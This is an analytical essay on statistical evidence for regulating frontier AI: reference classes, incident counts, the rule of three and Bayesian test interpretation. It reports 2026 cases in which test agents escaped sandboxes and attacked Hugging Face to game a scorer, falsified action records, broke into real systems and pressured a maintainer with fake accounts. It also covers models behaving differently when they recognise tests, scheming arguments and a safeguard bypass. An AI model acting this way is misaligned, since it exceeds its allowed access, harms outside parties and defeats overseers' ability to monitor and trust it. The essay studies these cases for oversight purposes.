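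Edward Cheng offers a way to choose in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). A wide class includes cases unlike the one in dispute, while a narrow class may contain so few cases that its rate is a fluke. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they choose between models of their data, and Cheng suggests borrowing their methods. He adds that a court needn't find the best of all possible classes, only the better of the two that the parties propose. One standard method, the Akaike information criterion, scores each way of grouping the cases as

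2 × (number of rates estimated) − 2 × ln(probability of the observed results at those rates),

and prefers the lower score.

Suppose the regulator's ten models include the company's three, all harmless, and seven from its rivals, four of them dangerous. A single rate for all ten scores 15.5, while separate rates for the company and its rivals score 13.6. Lower scores are better, so this result supports the company's case for separate rates. If one of the company's models had been dangerous and only three of its rivals' had been, the single rate would still score 15.5, but separate rates would score 17.4, which would support the regulator's case for a single rate.

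The method gives only weak support for its conclusions, because swapping two test results reverses its answer and its criterion is an approximation meant for larger samples. Three models drawn at random from the ten would all be harmless one time in six, so a company no more careful than its rivals could have three harmless models by chance. The regulator's class is also small. If the ten models are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval around the harm rate of four in ten runs from about 12% to 74%.

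Each side will also prefer the reference class that suits it. A developer will ask to be judged by its own rate if its record is clean and by the industry's if it is bad. Lawmakers can limit this by specifying the class in the rule before anyone knows the results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented AI incident of 2026 happened during a safety test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. In each task, a model receives vulnerable software and must retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran as agents, programs that take many actions in a row without human direction. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on closed environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

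According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been getting around these limits since May. They left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, and on May 26 some of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity took the shared service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7.

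Agents were back online the next day. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

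Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials, gained administrator access to parts of the company's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

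The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

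Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. On July 19, six days after the attack ended, OpenAI received an alert, which it connected to the attack the next day. The immediate harm was limited, but Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

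OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". One case shows that such an attack can happen, but estimating a rate from it is much harder. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, roughly 1% to 4% of them joined the attack, but more than half of those that used the message board did. The 700 agents that joined recruited and directed one another, so their decisions were not independent, although some agents refused to take part. Counting the attack as a single event would be as reasonable as counting 700 separate decisions.

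The conditions of the July test were also unusual. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with its commercial product could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A rate from the July test would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves for customers.

### The rest of the 2026 record

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during six test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

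| Model | What it did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real | 1 |
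| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried repeatedly to abandon the task, then took control of an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | 1 |

Anthropic published the number of runs it searched, so readers can calculate a rate. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six bad ones, or about 1 in 23,500. Its second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found seven, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, though the models had not behaved any better. A regulator would most want to know how often a model attacks outsiders when it is told to hack something and can reach the internet, and neither rate measures that.

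Other reports give no total. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Infosecurity Magazine reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had been sharing answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), which relies on an Axios report, puts the count at at least tens of thousands by late September. Most of those incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

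A count of AI incidents depends on what people call an incident. In April, Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a closed test environment, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains that the testers had told it to try. A tally of "escapes" that included this case would combine escapes made on instruction with those made against instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

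Records of people using AI to attack others have similar gaps. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 reported cyberattacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. According to the site, these figures count published reports, not actual attacks. Only 119 of its 289 entries since 2023 name the AI model, so most can't be used to calculate a rate for any particular model.

A count of reported incidents combines several quantities:

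reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share that someone finds and reports.

Reports of incidents may double because developers run their models more, because incidents happen more often per run, or because a larger share of incidents is found and reported. That share clearly rose in 2026, because companies began searching old records after July. When Anthropic contacted organizations affected by its first three incidents, the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. To estimate how often incidents happen, a regulator needs to know how many models, runs or hours the count covers and how thoroughly someone searched them. Developers have much of this information, but OpenAI had some of the numbers removed from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

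A developer that never searches its records will report no incidents. If regulators restricted companies according to their published totals, they would punish Anthropic for searching and reward rivals that had not searched. Regulators would need to make every developer search and report in the same way before using the totals to compare them.

### Sixty releases without a catastrophe

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that advocates of precaution fear. The record is too short for this to be strong evidence of safety, though people sometimes treat it that way. A short period without disasters is consistent with a wide range of risk levels.

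Suppose each release has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that *n* releases all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 60 releases without a catastrophe, we can rule out only a risk above about 5% per release with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

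| True risk per release | Chance that 60 releases cause no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The clean record is less than twice as likely at a risk of 0.1% as at a risk of 1%, so someone who already believed the higher figure has little reason to give it up. Yet under expected-loss reasoning, the difference between the two figures can determine whether the benefits of a ban outweigh its drawbacks.

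The 5% is an upper limit, not an estimate. An estimate requires an assumption about the risk, made before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the assumption that every possible rate is equally likely, gives the next release a 1 in 62 chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, and hardly anyone would accept it for a slightly improved chatbot.

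Releases are also not independent. Developers use similar training methods and data, and often build a new model from an older one. If the 60 releases were minor variants of 12 underlying models, they might count as only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to about 22%.

Past releases also differ from one another. Most early models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their developers did, so their clean records are little evidence of whether safeguards will hold for stronger ones. If only the last ten releases are comparable to the next, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate is about 26% per release. Even closely related models can behave very differently. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

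The enormous number of hours people have spent using these models does not justify a tiny upper limit on the risk, because hours of use are even less independent than releases. A million harmless conversations about recipes are almost no evidence of what would happen if a skilled terrorist used the same model. Observers would also find no human extinction in the record however high the risk had been, because nobody would survive to record one.

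### What expert forecasts add

Forecasts can cover events that have never happened, including the step from a dangerous capability to an attack. In a 2025 study of this step, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With strong safeguards on those models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

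These numbers are closer to what the regulator needs than a general probability of doom, because they compare the risk with and without a capability that someone can test. But they cover a world in which such models exist, so they don't measure how much one release contributes to the risk. The participants were also poor at predicting when models would reach this capability. They typically expected it in 2030 or later, but a separate test indicated that an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025.

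Experts disagree much more in surveys about extinction. In the 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Since that idea is central to many arguments for extinction risk, some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people have read.

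Past accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of long-term AI risk to trust. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts had put the risk of extinction far higher than skilled forecasters did. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the forecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated progress, the forecasters by more. But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

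In a 2024 essay against using extinction probabilities in policy, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think forecasters cannot demonstrate skill at estimating extinction risk. Forecasters show skill by making many predictions that turn out right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, then by the rule of three it would take about 300 comparable questions, with none of the events happening, to expose the mistake. There is no comparable set of questions about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people handle very small probabilities badly and partly because people who choose to study AI risk were often already worried about it.

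The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such numbers earlier that year in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that good forecasters assign useful probabilities to one-off events, such as elections and wars, even though no event exactly repeats another. This is a sound reply to the claim that a unique event can't have a probability. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, because forecasters' track records come mainly from events that are reasonably likely and happen soon.

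A better reply is that governments have to make some judgement about the risk. An official who ignores every estimate and does nothing acts as if the risk were too small to matter, and has no track record to support that assumption either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but an expensive ban doesn't meet that standard.

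### Counting the ways a model could go wrong

Some theoretical arguments also produce something like a base rate, by counting possible models instead of actual ones. The best known concerns scheming, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines more narrowly than DeepMind did, as behaving well in training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith's *counting argument* considers the many goals that training might give a model. Relatively few would make the model behave well in training for its own sake. But a model with almost any ambitious long-term goal might be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well to stop its developers from changing that goal. Because there are many more ways to be a schemer than another kind of well-behaved model, Carlsmith concludes that scheming deserves substantial probability unless training favours the other kinds. He put the overall chance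 at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods, but this was a judgement that also took other arguments into account, not a figure calculated from the count.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that counting arguments would also prove that neural networks don't work. There are vastly more ways for a network to fit its training examples and fail on new cases than to fit them and succeed. Someone who counted the possibilities would expect nearly every network to fail, but networks routinely succeed because training doesn't choose among those possibilities at random.

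The count also depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a model can be helpful, eager for high scores or a schemer, and each is equally likely, the chance of scheming is one in three. Counting schemers with ten different long-term goals as ten separate types raises the chance to ten in twelve. This is the reference class problem again, but worse, because no actual cases exist to show which list is better.

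Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that a proper count must give more weight to the possibilities that training reaches easily, such as simpler ones. Such a count would correctly predict that networks succeed on new examples, and it might still include many schemers. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on what training favours, and counting can't determine that.

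The 2026 incidents don't settle whether frontier models scheme. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This behavior was cheating rather than scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The absence of scheming from the record is only mildly reassuring, since a competent schemer would hide it.

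### Which rates can support which rules

The incident record is strong enough to justify requiring every frontier developer to isolate its tests, monitor them, and report what goes wrong. For such rules, the state needs to show that the danger is real and not confined to one company, and the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic show this without a precise rate. The same record is too uneven to rank developers or to justify keeping a model off the market.

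A count of dangerous capabilities, like the invented four in ten, could become the best base rate in this field, but only if testers gave every model the same test and the regulator fixed the definition of danger and the reference class beforehand. Even a small sample would then justify requiring the test for the next model. To justify a ban, the regulator would also have to estimate how often the capability leads to harm, and that estimate currently comes from forecasts.

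The lack of a catastrophe so far is good evidence against the claim that every new release is extremely dangerous, but it can't show that the risk is low enough to ignore. Forecasts are useful when a measure would be justified even if they were ten times too high, which is more often true of a reporting duty than of a ban. Counting arguments don't give a usable rate, but they are a good reason for testers to check whether models behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.

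## How much tests of one model add to the base rate

A test gives the regulator evidence about the company's own model, but any test can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The regulator therefore has to combine the result with the base rate, using Bayes' theorem.

### A hundred models and one test

Suppose the regulator now has a reference class of 100 comparable models, and 20 of them can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, so the base rate is 20%. A test detects this capability in 80% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models that don't. If testers ran it on all 100, it would flag 16 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, and clear 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones.

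Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 5%. Of the 24 that the test flags, 16 are dangerous, so an alarm raises it to about 67%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the counting. For a clean result it is

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05,

where 0.2 × 0.2 is the base rate times the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and 0.8 × 0.9 is the share of harmless models times the fraction of them that pass.

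Now suppose the test detects only 30% of dangerous models. It misses 14 of the 20, so 14 of the 86 models that pass are dangerous. The regulator learns little from a pass, which lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to about 16%. The table shows how the probability of danger changes with the base rate and the quality of the test, with a false alarm rate of 10% throughout.

| Base rate | Clean result, test detects 80% | Clean result, test detects 30% | Alarm, test detects 80% | Alarm, test detects 30% |
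|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 14% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 67% | 43% |
| 40% | 13% | 34% | 84% | 67% |

A regulator who has the good test and ignores it makes a serious mistake. Banning all 100 models would also stop the 76 that pass, 72 of which are harmless. Banning only the flagged models would stop 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 harmless ones.

Looking only at the particular model can be just as misleading. If the base rate is 2%, six out of seven alarms from even the good test are false. An alarm from the weak test makes danger more likely than not if the base rate is 40%, but not if it is 20%. A law that demands evidence about the model therefore also has to take the base rate into account, because the evidence can't be interpreted without it.

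The quality of the test also affects the precautionary calculation. In the earlier case, an attack would do $10 trillion in harm and a fully effective ban would cost $10 billion. With a base rate of 20% and no test, the ban is worth its cost if more than 1 in 200 dangerous models would lead to an attack. A clean result from the weak test raises that threshold only to about 1 in 160, while one from the good test raises it to about 1 in 50, which might well change the decision.

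Running more tests helps if they miss different things. Six clean results from independent weak tests lower the probability to about 5%, the same as one clean result from the good test. But if none of the six tests covers a particular branch of biology, a model that is dangerous only in that branch will pass them all.

### What British testers learned from Mythos 5

Unlike the invented test, tests of real frontier models mostly don't have known error rates, and their results can be hard to reconcile. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, illustrates this. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well several models could hack by having each one retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests ran with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment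 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

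AISI researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt a real person. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

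An interview is therefore a poor test of what a model will do halfway through a difficult task. A regulator who only questioned Mythos 5 could have passed it even though it attacked every time. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five other models. For three of the five, however, the gap almost disappeared when they simply asked whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends partly on how the question is worded.

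To find out how common this behaviour is, the researchers gave eight models 100 different simulated hacking challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
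| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the challenge was still going when the model reached the limit on how much text it can handle.

These results are a strong argument for testing each model. Six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, a base rate of 75%. A regulator relying on that figure would treat Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 alike, although Mythos 5 attempted an attack about 200 times as often. The developer's record isn't much of a guide either, since Anthropic's models had both the highest attack rate and the joint lowest. Newer models don't reliably do better, as the rate fell across Anthropic's releases after Mythos 5 but rose with each of the three OpenAI models.

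The good results are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put its true rate below about 1%. But the researchers ran 100 scenarios three times each, so the limit may be closer to 3%. Either limit applies to simulated hacking challenges and is weak evidence of how the model behaves in an ordinary office.

Other tests of the same models produced very different results. In its own tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable in alignment to Opus 4.8 and better than models from other developers, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. In AISI's later hacking scenarios, the two models' rates of attempted attacks differed by a factor of more than seven. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of AISI's runs, but did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulation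 of an earlier incident.

Both figures for Mythos 5.1 can be right, because AISI tested the model in a wide range of situations and counted only one kind of attack. But a regulator who saw only AISI's figure might allow the model's release, while one who saw only Anthropic's might block it. Regulators with good evidence about the same model could therefore disagree as sharply as regulators who had picked different reference classes.

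### When a model recognises a test

The test in the worked example checks for a capability, whereas UK AISI's scenarios check for misbehaviour. In November 2025 UK AISI called testing for misbehaviour a significantly harder scientific problem, because testers must find out what a model will do when it gets the chance, and not only what it can do. Capability tests may still overstate a model's skill if the model cheats, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

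Tests for misbehaviour are especially unreliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave well only then. Mythos 5 seldom seems to have suspected a test. Its written reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Claude models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether Anthropic has made its models better behaved or only better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

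The problem predates this incident. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic in 2025 called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model but also found it far better than earlier models at noticing tests. Researchers can't measure the problem from a model's writing alone, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its suspicion that it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports such unspoken suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview transcripts. More generally, models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

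Suppose the good test in the worked example detects 80% of dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If five in eight dangerous models recognise it, its detection rate falls to 0.8 × 3/8, or 30%, which is no better than the weak test's. Repeating it won't help much, since a model that recognises one such test will probably recognise the next. Harmless models pass whether or not they recognise the test, and more dangerous models now pass too, so the overall results may look better than before.

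Alarms can also mislead because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the simulator was inventing the results it received, so its rate of 32% might overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence. The attacks violated the model's instructions even if the targets were imaginary. Models are also sometimes wrong about what is imaginary. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as part of the exercise, often citing a file in his project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence that he was imaginary.

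A test that finds no misbehaviour is therefore easier to doubt than one that finds some. UK AISI can also detect misbehaviour early enough for the finding to be useful. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI ran its scenarios on that model before the public release and found more attacks than with two earlier OpenAI models.

Testers can make their tests more realistic and check whether they have succeeded by asking models to tell test conversations from real ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. That is encouraging, but testers would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models. The Institute for Security and Technology would rely more on gradual release and monitoring. Anthropic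 gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it widely inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that later use.

### Crash tests have a theory behind them

A more radical objection is that even a perfectly realistic test of an AI model can't support a prediction. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that safety tests work in other industries because a causal theory connects the test with later use. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand a slower one. Drug researchers know that body weight affects how a medicine works, so they can choose trial patients who represent the people who will take it. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a deep learning model's answer.

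Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy for children. A regulator tests whether the toy refuses dangerous requests, but by chance every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help". A model that has only learned to refuse requests containing that word passes every test, yet it will tell a child how to build a bomb if the request doesn't include the word. A longer list might contain some other accidental pattern, so they conclude that no benchmark of any size can show how a model will behave in future.

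This goes too far. Pollsters can learn a good deal about voters from a random sample without a precise theory of why people vote as they do. Similarly, a regulator could estimate roughly how often the toy fails from a random sample of its real conversations, at least for conversations like those. A positive result needs even less theory, since a model that has guided a novice through a dangerous procedure can evidently do so. The theory behind crash tests is also less tidy than the example suggests. In the 1990s, some airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions.

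The objection is much stronger when conditions change or when someone is searching for a weakness. A sample of ordinary conversations contains few people trying to build weapons, and those who do try will keep rephrasing a request until something works. Developers also adjust their models until they pass. Stanovsky and colleagues compare this to a well-known statistical problem: researchers who try enough hypotheses will find one that fits their data by chance. They add that keeping the test questions secret does not prevent it. In the worked example, the detection rate would gradually fall as more of the dangerous models passed.

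Critics point out that drugs sometimes have unexpected side effects too. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that scientists can then correct their theory of the drug, while AI researchers have no theory to correct. They propose that a person should oversee and answer for every high-risk use of deep learning, such as in medical devices, no matter how well the model performs in tests. This restriction is based only on facts about deep learning in general. It makes sense for the malfunctions that concern them, but it wouldn't address the risk of a novice using a model to make a biological weapon, because the person in charge of the model would be the danger.

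This objection also counts against relying on base rates. If tests reveal nothing about a model's later behaviour, the new model's result should leave the probability of danger at 20%, but the regulator got that 20% by testing 100 earlier models. Without tests, the regulator would have only incidents in actual use, which are too few and too incompletely recorded to replace test results.

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) reaches a more moderate conclusion from similar worries. It describes one-off approval as often weak oversight, because developers update their models and a system that does well in one setting can fail in another. The society recommends testing systems where people use them and comparing each updated model with the one it replaces. It also wants regulators to have the power to make firms generate evidence.

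Updating a model can move the regulator's estimate of its danger back towards the base rate. Suppose the model passed the good test, which lowered the probability of danger to about 5%, and the developer then retrained it. If there is an even chance that the retraining made the old result worthless, the probability is halfway between 5% and the base rate of 20%, or about 13%. Testing the retrained model would help the regulator more than arguing about whether the old result still applies.

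### Every test has a record of its own

Evidence about an individual also gets its value from facts about a group, although lawyers contrast it with group statistics. The regulator trusts the good test because it detected 80% of the dangerous models it was run on in the past. A court believes a witness partly because people with normal eyesight usually get colours right. Without some generalization of this kind, the regulator could not infer anything about a model from its test result.

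The test's detection rate is therefore also estimated from a reference class, which may be as small as the one behind the base rate. Suppose the 80% detection rate comes from ten models that long laboratory studies had shown to be dangerous, of which the test detected eight. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With a base rate of 20%, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, even if the false alarm rate is exactly right. If the ten models were too old to recognise a test, their detection rate may not apply to the new model at all.

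The sensitivity account of legal proof identifies a real difference between a base rate and a test result. Both rest on past cases, but only the test result depends on the facts about this model. If the company's model were harmless, the good test would probably have cleared it, but the base rate would still be 20 dangerous models out of the 100 in the reference class.

The difference is a matter of degree, however, because a test that detects 12% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones barely distinguishes between them. An alarm would raise a base rate of 20% only to 23%, yet a regulator looking for an excuse to ban the model could still call it individualized evidence. The developer could just as justifiably call a clean result proof of safety, although the probability of danger would still be almost 20%.

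## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because of evidence about one of them, so the order did not rely on base rates alone. But officials never published the evidence, Anthropic disputed it, and no body independent of both sides tested it. The case shows that requiring model-specific evidence gives a developer little protection when the state doesn't have to show that evidence to anyone.

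### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A disclaimer in the same section bars agencies from using that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, so the government kept its other legal powers.

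On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on June 11.

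The next day, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable for 19, which is why accounts differ on how long the episode lasted.

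### Two accounts of the same flaw

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being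 diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic's account differs on almost every point. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The company says it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor software weaknesses, all already known. It also says that outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

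Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

If these results are right, the demonstration added little or no risk. They only partly address the worry that a safeguard that failed once on a minor task might fail again on a serious one. Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026) points out that several public models can find many of the weaknesses Mythos finds. Mythos stands out because it can combine weaknesses into a working attack without help. The government may have feared that users could reach that ability through Fable, even though Amazon's researchers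 apparently had not.

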